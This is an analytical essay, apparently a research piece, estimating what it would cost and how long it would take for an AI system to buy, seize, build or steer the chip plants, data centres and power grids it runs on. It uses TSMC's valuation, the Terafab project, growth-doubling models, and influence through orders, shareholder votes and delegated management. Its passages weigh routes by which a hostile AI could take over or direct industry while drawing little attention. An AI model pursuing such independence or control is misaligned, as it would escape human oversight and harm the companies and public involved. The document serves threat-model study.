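TSMC plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, about a fifteenth as much as the nine cloud companies. This is around 40% of its annual revenue at the rate of the first half of the year, a little more than the 35% that BCG and SIA gave as typical for foundries. Adding TSMC's capex to the cloud companies' would not give the world's spending on AI, because some of the money would be counted twice. Part of what Microsoft pays for a server goes to Nvidia, part of that goes to TSMC, and TSMC spends some of it on new fabs.

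### Tobin's q

Economists compare the price of a company with the cost of its assets using a ratio named after James Tobin:

q = (market value of the shares + debt) ÷ replacement cost of the assets

The hypothetical company with $30 billion of shares and a $10 billion factory has a q of 3 if it has no debt.

TSMC's latest market value is $1.86 trillion, according to a 19 November report by the Taiwanese broadcaster 三立新聞網, *全球50大企業洗牌！輝達遭微軟超車跌第3 台積電被這家擠下退居第7* (2026). The best simple estimate of the replacement cost is the $313 billion that TSMC originally paid for its plant. Dividing the market value by this cost gives a q of 5.9. Even $50 billion of debt would add less than 0.2. Cash matters slightly more. A buyer would get it too, so each $100 billion of cash would lower q by about 0.3.

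The replacement cost is the weak part of the calculation, because rebuilding old plant would cost more than TSMC first paid. If the true figure were twice as high, q would be 3. Using the plant's depreciated value of $135 billion would raise q to nearly 14, but that value is far below the replacement cost. For q to be 1, TSMC's plant would have to cost $1.86 trillion to replace, which is about what all the world's chip factories would have cost at 2021 prices, based on BCG and SIA's figures. So TSMC's q is almost certainly well above 1, though nobody can say whether it is 3 or 6.

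TSMC's q also depends on the valuation date. With the same $313 billion of plant, it was 4.6 at the end of March, when PwC valued the company at $1.43 trillion, and 6.7 on 5 May. Part of the increase may be because the broker behind the May figure used New York share prices, which are usually higher than Taipei's.

Tobin proposed that q should guide investment. If a company can build a factory for $10 billion and investors will value it at $30 billion, it should build one, and so should its rivals. As they do, the extra output pushes prices and profits down until a factory is worth about what it costs. When q is below 1, buying an existing company makes more sense than building a new one.

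Nobody has managed to copy TSMC, although there is a rush to build, as this reasoning says there should be when q is 5.9. That figure is an average over everything TSMC already has, including things that don't appear in the cost of its plant. The next factory may be worth much less than 5.9 times its cost, particularly if someone other than TSMC builds it. An outsider might spend $25 billion on a fab and end up with one worth $10 billion.

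### Why the shares cost more than the machines

Some of the difference is know-how. TSMC's engineers have spent decades learning how to get a high share of working chips from each wafer, and the company recorded most of what it paid them as wages and research, not as plant. A fair replacement cost would include the cost of relearning this. Including it would lower q, perhaps by a lot, but would also raise the cost of building for an AI system that lacked the knowledge.

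TSMC's worth also depends on its customers. Fortune (2025) reports that analysts credit the company's success to its lead in the most advanced chips and its close ties with Nvidia and Apple. Wendell Huang, its finance chief, thinks the reason is simpler. TSMC sells no products of its own, so it never competes with its customers. Samsung and Intel also make chips for others, but they sell their own products too. Chip designers want to know that a factory's owner won't use their plans against them, and a newcomer can't earn that trust by building a bigger fab. An AI system that had secretly taken control of TSMC would keep that trust only until customers found out.

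When demand for advanced chips exceeds what the fabs can make, the owner of a working fab can also charge well above cost until someone finishes a new fab. TSMC's net profit rose 68.7% to a record in the third quarter of 2026 because of demand for AI hardware, according to Euronews' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026).

All of this affects the share price through the profit that investors expect. A simple formula shows how:

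q = (R − g) ÷ (r − g)

R is the yearly profit as a share of what the plant would cost to replace, r is the return investors demand, and g is the rate at which they expect the company to grow forever. To grow at that rate, the company has to reinvest profit equal to a share g of the replacement cost each year, so g also appears in the numerator.

A company that earns 30% a year on its plant while investors demand 10% has a q of 30 ÷ 10 = 3 if it never grows. If it grows by 6% a year, its q is 24 ÷ 4 = 6, about the same as TSMC's. These rates are invented, and no company grows forever, but the formula explains why prices swing so much. If investors cut their growth forecast from 6% to 4%, the company's q falls to 26 ÷ 6, or 4.3, and it loses more than a quarter of its market value. Nvidia's fall since October is not much larger.

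The same formula gives a q of 1 when R equals r, so a company that earns only the return investors demand is worth what its machines cost, no matter how fast it grows.

### Competing with a fab that has already paid for itself

Suppose a new fab costs $25 billion, makes 500,000 wafers a year, and needs its machines replaced after five years. Its owner has to recover $10,000 on each wafer before paying for wages, chemicals and electricity. If those cost another $5,000 per wafer, the fab loses money at any price below $15,000.

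Suppose a rival has an identical, working fab that it has already written off. The rival covers its costs at any price above $5,000. It could charge $12,000 and take in $3.5 billion a year more than it spends, while the newcomer would lose $1.5 billion a year at that price. TSMC is in a strong position to do this because it has written off 69% of what it paid for its machinery.

Once the newcomer has spent the $25 billion, it too is better off selling at $12,000 than closing its fab. The threat matters earlier, when investors are deciding whether to fund the fab. They have to believe that prices will stay above $15,000 for long enough, even though the incumbent could survive at a third of that.

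The advantage is smaller for the newest chips. A fab old enough to have paid for itself usually can't make them without expensive new machines, so TSMC has to build too. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) links a fall in the company's third-quarter gross margin to larger shipments of chips made with its new 2-nanometre process. Such a fall is to be expected, because new production lines usually start out with heavy depreciation and more faulty wafers. TSMC still made a record profit that quarter, and it could spread these costs over a large and profitable business, which a newcomer with a single fab could not do.

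Shortages also protect newcomers, because established companies with full order books have no reason to cut prices. This is one reason so many companies are building now.

The incumbents' low costs are a serious obstacle for an AI system that has to earn money from the fab or persuade people to lend it the money. If it wants chips only for its own use, it doesn't have to beat anybody's price, but it would still be paying $15,000 for something it could buy for $12,000. Spending the extra $3,000 to avoid depending on a supplier would be worthwhile only if the AI system expected that supplier to cut it off.

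### Where the cost gap points

If taking over existing companies means buying them, the high cost of building is not a reason to take over a company whose q is above 1, because it would cost more to buy than to build. TSMC's owners would want at least $1.86 trillion for a company whose plant cost $313 billion. A bare majority of the shares, with a premium of 30%, would still cost about $1.2 trillion, nearly four times as much as the plant. Buying compares even worse with building if the buyer only wants to keep AI running, because it would need only about 6% of TSMC's output but would have to pay for the other 94% as well.

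The argument could still hold in either of two cases. The first is that control costs much less than ownership. Ignoring premiums, buying control of a company costs less than rebuilding its plant if control takes less than 1/q of the shares. For TSMC, 1/q is 17%, or 33% if its q is really 3. Whether somebody with 17% of the shares could direct a company like TSMC depends on votes, boards and governments rather than share prices. Somebody who got control through an order, a management job or a threat might not need any shares.

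Buying the same machines also might not give an AI system everything TSMC has. If it could order $313 billion of machines but could not get them to produce good chips for ten years, their low cost would not help. TSMC's high market value would then be a fair price for the knowledge the AI system lacked and the years it would save. An AI system that could work out the knowledge for itself would have much less reason to pay that price.

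The two bills buy different things. Somebody who pays $1.86 trillion for TSMC's shares gets an asset worth that much, which earns profits and can secure loans, while somebody who spends $25 billion on a fab that only an AI system will use may never be able to sell it for anything. The real cost of buying is therefore only the premium plus whatever damage the buyer later does to the company, although the buyer must still find the $1.86 trillion. The damage could also be very large. If the new owner stopped serving Apple and Nvidia to make chips for itself, most of the profit would vanish and the share price would collapse, so a buyer with hostile plans would have to choose between using the factories and keeping most of the shares' value.

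Electricity grids are probably an exception. American regulators generally let a grid company earn a set return on its depreciated investment, which keeps its market value fairly close to the depreciated value of its assets. Joshua Rhodes's estimates put that depreciated value at only about 30% to 40% of what the whole American grid would cost to replace. If the owners' shares and debt are worth about the same, q is around 0.3 to 0.4, and it would be about 0.6 at most even if investors paid half as much again. Buying would then be much cheaper than building, so the simple version of the argument works for wires and power stations, though it fails for chips.

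### Replacement costs in years of spending

Dividing the replacement totals by current capex shows how large they are compared with what companies already spend.

| | Cost, $ trillion | Years of the nine cloud companies' capex at the 2026 rate ($957 billion) | At the 2027 forecast ($1.5 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | 0.8–2.5 | 0.8–2.6 | 0.5–1.7 |
| Minimum base | 1.0–3.9 | 1.0–4.1 | 0.7–2.6 |
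| Replica of the supporting economy | 6–59 | 6–62 | 4–39 |

So the minimum base would cost as much as nine companies now spend in one to four years. Gas plants to power all the world's AI data centres would cost $88 billion by the central estimate, or about five weeks of the same companies' spending.

Chip plants look more expensive next to the budget of TSMC, which builds most of the advanced ones. The low estimate for plants, tools and materials is $175 billion, or nearly three years of TSMC's capital spending. The high estimate is $1,225 billion, or about 20 years. The four plants alone would cost $70 billion, or just over one year of that spending.

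These years measure the cost against annual spending, not how long construction would take. The nine companies could not build a second set of data centres in 2027 just by doubling their budgets, because their suppliers are already busy and much of the extra money would go on higher prices.

The figures also assume that the builder has the combined budget of nine of the world's richest companies. With 1% of that budget, about $10 billion a year, the minimum base would take 100 to 400 years. An AI system that started with a modest income would therefore find it far easier to influence how these companies spend their money than to earn as much itself. A system that was already planning their data centres would be handling enough money to pay for a minimum base every few years.

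### How much of the spending only keeps things going

If Brightman is right that only a third of the big cloud companies' AI spending adds capacity, about $320 billion of the $957 billion would go to growth. An AI system that had to keep the existing data centres up to date while it built the minimum base would then need 3 to 12 years of that growth spending.

But two-thirds for replacement looks too high for 2026, when the four American companies' capex is put at $650 billion. If everything they bought from 2024 to 2026 loses value evenly over five years, it loses about $190 billion during 2026, or 30% of that year's capex. If it lasts only three years, the loss is about $320 billion, or half. Including equipment bought before 2024 would raise both figures, while allowing for buildings, which last for decades, would lower them. The share is this low because spending has grown so fast that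 most of the equipment is nearly new. If replacement takes 30% to 50% of capex, the nine companies would have $480 billion to $670 billion left for growth, enough to pay for the minimum base in 1.5 to 8 years.

Brightman's figure may be a better guide to what happens when the boom slows. If capex stayed level for as long as the equipment lasts, all of it would go to replacement and capacity would stop growing.

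The same arithmetic applies to anyone who captures a stock of chips. The servers and networks in the world's AI data centres would cost about $0.9 trillion to replace in the central case. They lose $180 billion of value a year if they last five years and $300 billion a year if they last three, or between $0.5 billion and $0.8 billion a day. The new owner would have to spend that much to keep the stock as good as it was.

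A shortage can slow this down. H100s, which went on sale in 2022, still rented for $2.35 an hour in March 2026. An attacker who wanted rental income could make good money from old chips for a while.

An attacker with rivals would be worse off. If the world's stock of AI computing kept tripling every year, as it did in 2025, an attacker who seized 30% of it and added nothing would have 10% after a year and about 3% after two. Seizing all of it would avoid the problem only if nobody else could make more chips. Fabs are therefore a better target than data centres, because a working fab produces new chips every week, but they are also much harder to run without their staff.

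## How long would a new base take to build, even with the money?

A builder with enough money could have a very large data centre running within about two years if someone else made the chips. A new fab takes three to five years to reach full output, even for TSMC, and a builder who also had to develop the machines inside it would need longer. Time is therefore a stronger reason than cost to capture existing industry. How much stronger depends on how quickly AI-run factories could build more factories, and estimates of that are rough.

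### Why a fab takes longer than a data centre

Colossus 2 shows how fast a data centre can be built. Its owner started work in 2025, using an existing warehouse, and it has already passed a gigawatt. That speed depended on Nvidia having chips to sell, and on the years TSMC and the memory makers had already spent building their plants.

Epoch AI also uses its satellite images and permits to date the first land clearing, the first sign of operation, and when the whole site reaches one gigawatt. By default, it assumes 150 days from a finished roof to first operation, for fitting out the building, installing the racks and connecting the network. The dates are approximate, because a site may already have 1.2 or 1.5 gigawatts by the time a new permit or photograph shows that it has passed one gigawatt.

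The same stage takes much longer in a chip plant. TSMC had finished the building for its second Arizona fab by January 2026 and planned to install the machines that year, according to a company statement on SemiWiki, a chip industry website. It expects volume production in the second half of 2027, at least about eighteen months after January 2026. TSMC had planned on 2028 until its American customers urged it to speed up, Focus Taiwan reports.

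A data centre can open one hall at a time, because each rack works as soon as it has power, cooling and a network connection, but a fab can't sell any chips until every step of its process works. A wafer takes around three months to go through every step, and a fault in one can ruin it, so engineers may wait weeks to find out whether a change helped. Getting from a few good chips per wafer to a profitable number takes many rounds of changes.

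C. C. Wei, who runs TSMC, told analysts in the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output. Wei said there are "no shortcuts," and in July TSMC (2026) said that developing a new generation of chips, building the capacity and ramping it up takes five to seven years in total.

TSMC's own record fits what Wei says, although he has an interest in making his rivals' plans sound slow and was answering a question about one of them in April. TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in 2020 and began volume production there in the last quarter of 2024. A second fab in Japan should begin volume production in 2028. TSMC also has good reason to hurry, since its customers want more chips than it can make, and it has raised its budget twice this year. If spending a few billion dollars more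 could take a year off the schedule, it presumably would have done so.

AI systems could probably shorten some of this time. They might help most with process development, which accounts for much of the difference between Wei's two estimates. They would help less with pouring concrete or reducing the time a wafer takes to go through the production line.

### Waiting for machines, people and power

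A fab builder has to order machines long before it has a building to put them in. TSMC says it plans capacity with its toolmakers well in advance and foresees no bottleneck. A newcomer has no such arrangement and would wait behind companies that do. Toolmakers can expand, but slowly. An analyst on TSMC's July call said ASML had just announced more capacity in 2028 for extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines.

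Packaging capacity is also short. Wei said TSMC's packaging plants are so full that they limit his customers' growth, and that he would welcome other companies' packaging technology if it eased the load on those plants.

Skilled workers are scarce too. In 2023 TSMC postponed the start of its first Arizona fab from 2024 to 2025, saying it couldn't find enough people who knew how to install the equipment, and it sent technicians from Taiwan to help. In the end the fab started in late 2024. AI systems could coach less experienced workers through much of this, but workers would still be needed on site. A second or third fab built at the same time would also need the same technicians.

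Data centre developers more often have to wait for electricity. A grid operator has to study how a new gigawatt load would affect the network, and then somebody has to build the lines and substations, which can take years. Developers can avoid some of the delay by installing gas turbines on site, as the owner of Colossus 2 did, but then they have to wait for turbines unless they can rent some.

These waits overlap, so the longest one determines how long the base takes to build. A builder with enough money can shorten some of them by outbidding another customer for a machine or a turbine. But that only moves the builder up the queue, and the customers it outbids will want to know who is buying. A builder big enough to replace the whole industry couldn't jump the queue, because most of the orders in it would be its own.

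### Terafab

Terafab, a joint venture between two of Elon Musk's companies, Tesla and SpaceX, is the closest there is to a real test of building outside the established chipmakers. The companies expect to need more than a terawatt (1,000 gigawatts) of new computing chips a year for cars, humanoid robots and data centres in space. That is more than the world makes now, according to the project's website, cited in ABC News' *What to know about Elon Musk's massive $16.8 billion chip factory* (2026). The two companies were worth more than $3 trillion together in August, so money is less of an obstacle for them than for nearly anyone else.

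The announced first phase of Terafab, Elon Musk's chip-making project, would cost $16.8 billion and be built on land that SpaceX owns in Grimes County, Texas. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape* describes a campus that would make, package and test processors and memory, work normally split among separate plants. Construction has begun, and the total cost could reach $119 billion, according to Jin (2026), in *Началось строительство гигантского Terafab*.

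Even $119 billion is far too little for a terawatt a year, which analysts at Bernstein estimated would take $5 trillion or more. Such estimates work backwards from power to chips, and then to the factories that make them. Rasgon's numbers allow a rough check. If the foundry's share of a gigawatt of servers is $1.4 billion, a terawatt a year is $1.4 trillion of foundry work a year, about nine times TSMC's present revenue. TSMC needs $313 billion of plant to earn $152 billion a year, so at the same ratio the processors alone would take $2.9 trillion of plant.

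Terafab would also need memory capacity, and reportedly plans to make seven memory wafers for every three logic wafers. If we guess that capacity for a memory wafer costs a third as much as capacity for a logic wafer, memory adds $2.2 trillion, bringing the total to $5.1 trillion. If both cost the same, the total is nearly $10 trillion. Bernstein's estimate therefore looks reasonable, and perhaps low. Bernstein's figure would pay for more than twice as much plant as all the world's chip factories had in 2021.

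By this estimate, the $16.8 billion phase is about one three-hundredth of the $5 trillion that Musk's goal would require, and it would not quite pay for one of TSMC's most advanced fabs. An AI system that only needed to replace today's computing capacity would need far less than a terawatt a year, so the $5 trillion is the cost of enormous growth rather than of independence.

Terafab has also given suppliers a nearer target of a million wafers a month by 2032, including 300,000 logic wafers, according to the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, as cited in 张 (2026), *400亿美元大单！马斯克旗下Terafab考虑向ASML采购光刻机*. If each logic wafer brought in $20,000 to $50,000, a deliberately wide range, meeting that target in full would supply enough logic wafers for roughly 50 to 130 gigawatts of servers a year, or at most about an eighth of a terawatt.

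Intel joined Terafab in April, and the first phase is likely to use 14A, a manufacturing process Intel developed. This should save Terafab several of the years that Wei says a new generation of chips takes, but it means an established chipmaker supplies the hardest part.

TSMC might have supplied it instead, but in October TSMC and Musk disagreed publicly about who would run Terafab. *TSMC 회장 "테라팹 운영은 우리가"…머스크에 선긋기* (박, 2026) gives the fullest account. On 7 October Reuters reported Musk as saying that his own companies would build and run Terafab, though TSMC could sublet part of it. Three days later he told a gathering of Tesla fans that Terafab would start with standard machines, modify them to work faster, and build its own wherever they held up production. He said he had toured TSMC's and Samsung's fabs and noticed that neither company used custom equipment.

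Wei replied on TSMC's earnings call on 15 October that he was open to different forms of ownership and cooperation, but that TSMC had to operate the fab. *Taiwan Semiconductor Wants In on SpaceX's Terafab* (Duprey, 2026) calls this his one firm condition. People in the industry told 박 that chipmakers fear teaching a customer enough to turn it into a competitor. Wei didn't give that as his reason, but it would explain why he cares more about running the plant than owning it. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to build an independent base, because the company with the most knowledge may take the money and make the chips but still refuse to hand over that knowledge.

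Five days later Musk said ASML and other toolmakers had sped up their deliveries. He hoped for volume production in the third or fourth quarter of 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite*, but he called the date highly aspirational, with "big error bars". Wei's three to five years, counted from August 2026, would end between 2029 and 2031. On the same call Musk said his AI companies wanted 13 gigawatts of computing by the end of 2027. Even on his own schedule, they would have to use other companies' chips to install more than a third as much computing as the whole world has now, before Terafab sold its first batch.

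张 reported on 3 December that Terafab might want as many as 100 EUV machines by 2030. At about $400 million each, they would cost $40 billion, more than twice the budget for the whole first phase. ASML sold 44 EUV machines to all its customers in 2024, and its forecasts include hardly any of Terafab's order. At least one machine due at the end of 2026 has slipped to early 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's Terafab will reportedly receive its first EUV tool from ASML* reports that Terafab's first machine is due in mid-2027 and could sit idle until the building is ready. Tesla and Terafab are considering using Intel's own plants if Terafab is late. No deal with TSMC had emerged by then.

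Terafab has not made a chip yet, so it can't show that an outsider will fail. But two of the world's richest companies, with a friendly state government and a toolmaker willing to hurry, still expect to wait more than two years for their first real output, and they depend on Intel and ASML to get it. They have not tried to replace ASML, which an AI system that couldn't trust its suppliers would also have to do. The AI might be a much better engineer than anyone at Terafab, but the project gives no basis for estimating how much time that would save.

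### Growing from a seed

An AI system wouldn't have to pay for everything at the start. It could build a small base, use it to make machines for a larger one, and carry on. If the base doubles at a steady pace, the time it needs is

time = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ seed)

The seed is what the builder starts with, and the logarithm counts how many times it has to double. Growing from $20 billion to $5 trillion is a 250-fold increase, or about eight doublings. Starting with $1 trillion of captured assets requires only a fivefold increase, or about 2.3 doublings. Capturing those assets saves between five and six doublings whatever the target, because they are fifty times the size of the $20 billion seed.

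How much time that saves depends on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | From $20 billion to $5 trillion | From $1 trillion to $5 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 8 months | 10 weeks |
| 6 months | 4 years | 1.2 years |
| 1 year | 8 years | 2.3 years |
| 2 years | 16 years | 4.6 years |
| 6 years | 48 years | 14 years |

The six-year row is roughly today's pace, since the most recent doubling of the world's robot stock took six years. The one-year row comes from *The Industrial Explosion*, a note by Davidson and Hadshar (2025) for the research group Forethought. They assume that AI systems can control robots as well as people control their bodies, but that the machinery is no better than today's. They call their work rough, but two methods both gave them about a year.

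One way to estimate the build time is to compare what factories produce with what they cost. American manufacturers had $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment in 2022 and added $2.6 trillion of value. If all that value took the form of new factories and machines, the stock would double in about two years (5.4 ÷ 2.6). Davidson and Hadshar then guess that very capable AI managers could make factories two to four times as productive, which would cut the doubling time to a year or less. They ignore the cost of human labour, very roughly half the total, on the grounds that automated factories can run all night.

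The other method is to ask how soon a robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock and twice as well as the average person would do the work of six, worth $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But the price would only be that low if the robot maker could use existing factories. Building new ones every few months would be very expensive, so Davidson and Hadshar raise the estimate to between one and two years, then halve it because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's price. They give this method less weight. Their appendix ends with an estimate of "a few years", so they don't hold firmly to one year.

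Construction delays are the main reason to expect something slower. Davidson and Hadshar treat them as a small factor, because determined builders have put up very ambitious factories in under a year. That may be true of car plants, but nobody has done it with an advanced fab. The effect of a delay is easy to work out. Suppose a base makes enough machinery to double in a year, but each new plant takes L years to open. The plants opening today come from the output of the base as it was L years ago, when it was smaller. Its growth rate g then satisfies

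g = 0.69 × e^(−gL)

where 0.69 is the growth rate that gives a one-year doubling with no delay. With a delay of one year, the doubling time rises to 1.6 years. With three years, the low end of Wei's range for a fab, it rises to 2.4. Eight doublings would then take 19 years, and the captured trillion would need five and a half.

Learning, by contrast, speeds up growth. As a company makes more of something, it usually finds cheaper ways to make it, and robots that cost half as much can double in number twice as fast. Based on other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the doubling time to halve after every one to five doublings, and think it could eventually fall to weeks or days. If it starts at a year and halves after every three doublings, the $20 billion seed reaches $5 trillion in five years instead of eight. The captured $1 trillion still takes 2.3 years, because it gets there before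 the first halving. If the doubling time halves after every doubling, the seed takes two years and the captured assets take 1.6.

In that last case, capture saves only about five months, which might not be worth a war. Capture saves the most time if factories are slow to copy themselves and slow to improve, and very little if they improve very fast. An AI system that expected rapid improvement could reasonably decide to build a new base instead, particularly if building attracted less attention.

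All of this assumes a base that makes all its own parts, which a $20 billion base almost certainly couldn't do. The cheapest set of chip plants, toolmakers and materials suppliers came to $175 billion, excluding robots and mines. A smaller base would have to buy the missing parts from people, so it would grow only as fast as its sales and suppliers allowed, and it would wait in the same queues as Terafab. It might have to complete five of its eight doublings before it was large enough for the formula to apply.

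Assuming a trillion dollars of captured assets has a similar flaw. Data centres can't make pumps, so the assets would have to be the right kinds, in roughly the right proportions. If half of them stopped working after the takeover, the AI would need one more doubling, which would take another year at Forethought's pace.

### Converting factories that already exist

If there are factories to convert, nobody has to start by building new ones. Davidson and Hadshar expect existing factories to switch to making robots early on, until there are none left to spare. By then, they think, robots would be good enough to make new factories cheaper to build.

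The usual precedent is American car plants in the Second World War. In early 1942 General Motors began converting five of its east coast plants to build naval aircraft designed by Grumman. Grumman sent sample aircraft held together with temporary fasteners, so that car workers could take them apart to see how they fitted together. The first fighter flew within about eight months, but production stayed low until 1943. The plants had made about 13,000 aircraft by the end of the war. Ford instead built a new plant at Willow Run, near Detroit. Ford started work in spring 1941, finished the first bombers in autumn 1942, and reached a rate of one an hour only in 1944. Conversion produced its first aircraft in roughly half the time, but both routes took a year or more to reach large numbers.

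Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who led the writing of the scenario *AI 2027*, argues that if people could convert car factories to make bombers in a few years, superintelligent AI systems with a government behind them could convert car factories to make robots faster. The comparison is fair for metalwork, motors, batteries and assembly, which cars and robots have in common. A humanoid robot is also much smaller than a bomber.

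Reorganising existing factories works less well for chips. A robot needs a processor, and a car plant can't be reorganised to make one. Tesla, for example, has car factories and a robot design, but AI5, the chip for both its robots and its self-driving cars, may miss its 2027 date for mass production. One reason, according to 张, is that a design partner gave its limited share of TSMC's capacity to more profitable orders from customers such as Microsoft and Google.

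Chipmakers do convert their own plants. TSMC is moving machines from its 5-nanometre lines to 3-nanometre production, and plans to close two old fabs and use the space for newer chips. This adds capacity sooner than a new building would, but TSMC already knows both processes and owns the machines. An outsider would need both the plant and its engineers to do the same.

Conversion therefore favours whoever can direct existing factories, who is not always their owner. In 1942, the American government stopped the sale of new cars to civilians and offered contracts for aircraft. General Motors, which the government did not own, converted its own plants in response.

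## How much control can be had without buying or seizing?

An AI system could use a lot of industry, and gain some influence over how it runs, for a tiny fraction of what the companies are worth. Customers that own no memory plants have already reserved about half of the world's memory-chip capacity. In 2021 a fund with about 0.02% of ExxonMobil's shares got three people onto its board. But suppliers, shareholders, employers or voters can take this kind of influence back, so how useful it is to a hostile AI system depends on how hard that would be.

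### Using, owning and directing

In a single data centre, a property company may own the building and a cloud company the chips, while an AI developer rents the chips and a scheduling program assigns jobs to them.

The developer uses the chips and gets what they produce. The cloud company owns them, so it collects the rent, can sell them, and decides anything the rental contract doesn't cover. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) defines ownership as that last right. It matters most when something unexpected happens. For example, the owner chooses who loses power first in a shortage if the contract doesn't specify it.

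Direction means deciding what an asset does, such as which products a factory makes, which customers it serves first and what the company builds next. At a large listed company the shareholders own the factories and the managers direct them. The chief executive may make these decisions without owning any shares, while someone with a million dollars of shares may have no say in them.

An AI system that only wanted to keep running would need the use of enough chips. To deny chips to its rivals, or to have industry build things that no paying customer wants, it would need the power to direct companies. Owning those companies would matter mainly because owners can appoint and dismiss the people who run them.

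### Customers

Renting is the simplest way to get access to chips, but it is expensive in the long run. Epoch AI puts the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $8.5 billion a year. If its chips were packed as densely as those in Colossus 2, that would be about $0.82 an hour for the computing power of one H100. Renting at the March 2026 price of $2.35 an hour costs nearly three times as much, but avoids the data centre's upfront cost of $38 billion.

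A big enough customer also gets some influence over its supplier. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips, earned 62% of its 2024 revenue from Microsoft, according to the prospectus for its share sale. A supplier that dependent on one customer has strong reasons to build where and when that customer wants.

Ordering chips works much the same way. Nvidia designs processors but owns no fabs, so TSMC makes its chips. TSMC decides how much capacity to build partly based on what Nvidia expects to buy. A customer can make its forecast more believable by paying in advance or promising to buy a minimum amount. In October 2025, Nvidia had about $50 billion of such commitments for supplies and manufacturing capacity, according to its quarterly accounts.

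An AI system that only wanted to renew today's computing capacity could order about $9.5 billion of foundry work a year instead of spending $1.2 trillion on a majority of TSMC's shares. Memory, servers and electricity would cost far more than the foundry work, but the system would have to pay for those even if it bought TSMC.

Many such orders together can tie up a large share of an industry's output, as has happened with memory chips. Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026) cites an estimate by IDC, a market research firm, that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of available memory capacity. With less memory left for phones, IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise by about 29% in 2026, and the number of phones priced under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. BCG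 and SIA's figures implied that replacing all the world's memory plants would cost about $630 billion. If so, customers have tied up the output of more than $300 billion worth of plants without owning any of them.

Rival companies did this by ordering the same chips at the same time, and the memory makers went along because the orders were profitable. An AI system could hardly get half an industry to work for it alone this way unless it had as much money as all those companies combined.

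Suppliers can also stop selling. Huawei, the Chinese phone and network equipment maker, provided about 14% of TSMC's revenue in 2019. In May 2020 the American government restricted chips made for Huawei with American technology. TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei and ended deliveries four months later. TSMC's revenue still grew by about 25% that year, because other customers wanted the capacity. Microsoft could have hurt CoreWeave much more by leaving than Huawei could hurt TSMC, so a customer's share of a supplier's revenue matters less than whether the supplier could replace that customer.

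Even a welcome customer may get chips and nothing else, as Musk's companies found when TSMC insisted on running Terafab.

### Shareholders

Engine No. 1, a small investment fund, owned about $40 million of ExxonMobil's shares when it challenged the company's board in 2021. It argued that Exxon was spending badly and had no serious plan for a world that used less oil. Exxon had lost about $22 billion the year before, so many shareholders were ready to listen. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, which together held about a fifth of the shares, each backed some of the fund's candidates, and three of the candidates won seats on the twelve-member board.

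The fund supplied the candidates and the argument, but nearly all the votes came from other shareholders. That makes the case a poor model for a hostile takeover of TSMC. An AI system might well persuade shareholders to build more fabs for AI chips while such chips are profitable, but their shares would lose most of their value if TSMC stopped serving Apple and Nvidia. Three directors out of twelve also couldn't give Exxon orders, and in 2023 the company agreed to buy Pioneer, an American oil producer, for about $60 billion.

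Some founders don't need anybody's agreement. Meta and Alphabet each have a class of shares with ten votes apiece, held mostly by their founders. If founders hold a fraction f of a company's shares in this form, and every other share has one vote, then

founders' share of the votes = 10f ÷ (10f + 1 − f)

Mark Zuckerberg has about 13% of Meta's shares. Counting ten votes for each of his shares and one for each of the others, he has 1.3 ÷ 2.17, or about 60%, of the votes. On the same count, he would have a majority with anything over one-eleventh of the shares, or 9.1%.

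An outsider can't simply buy this kind of control, because founders' shares normally become ordinary shares when sold. An AI system would have to influence the founder, or help somebody start a new company on the same terms. Investors in the new company would have to accept those terms, as Meta's did, and they usually accept them only from a founder they trust to make them a lot of money.

TSMC gives every share one vote, so the formula doesn't help there. Control of TSMC would be cheaper than copying its plant if it took less than 17% of the shares. Taiwanese law helps minority shareholders by letting them cast all their votes for directors for one candidate. With ten seats, a holder needs just over one-eleventh of the votes to be sure of one seat and just over two-elevenths, or 18.2%, to be sure of two. A 17% stake, costing more than $300 billion, would therefore guarantee only one seat.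 Taiwan's government holds only about 6% and already has a representative on the board.

AI systems might become better able to influence shareholders' votes as investors use them for advice. In January 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that JPMorgan's asset management arm, which manages more than $7 trillion, would stop using outside advisers on American shareholder votes and analyse the votes with its own AI tool. The bank's staff still decide how to vote, but they have handed part of the job to software, as managers in many other firms are doing.

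### Managers and workers

An AI system can direct a company without placing orders with it or owning its shares if the company puts the system in charge of decisions. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) argues that companies will do this because it cuts costs and wins customers, and that competition will push even reluctant companies to do the same.

Suppose two firms each sell a product for $100 that costs $90 to make. One lets AI systems plan its production and purchasing, which cuts its costs by 8% to $82.80. It can now charge $92 and still make $9.20 on each sale, while the other firm, which keeps its human planners, makes only $2 if it matches that price. Even if the second firm's managers have good reasons to distrust the AI, they probably can't keep refusing to use it for long on a fifth of their old profit.

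The best measurements of how far this has gone come from AI companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised the work Claude led, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work for these figures. Those models may overrate Claude's role, so the increase is more informative than the level, provided the raters applied the same standard in both months.

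An earlier Anthropic experiment tested Claude's judgement by comparing its choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. Choosing next steps is closer to directing research than writing code is, because research consists largely of such choices. However, each choice is small, and someone else has already picked the project.

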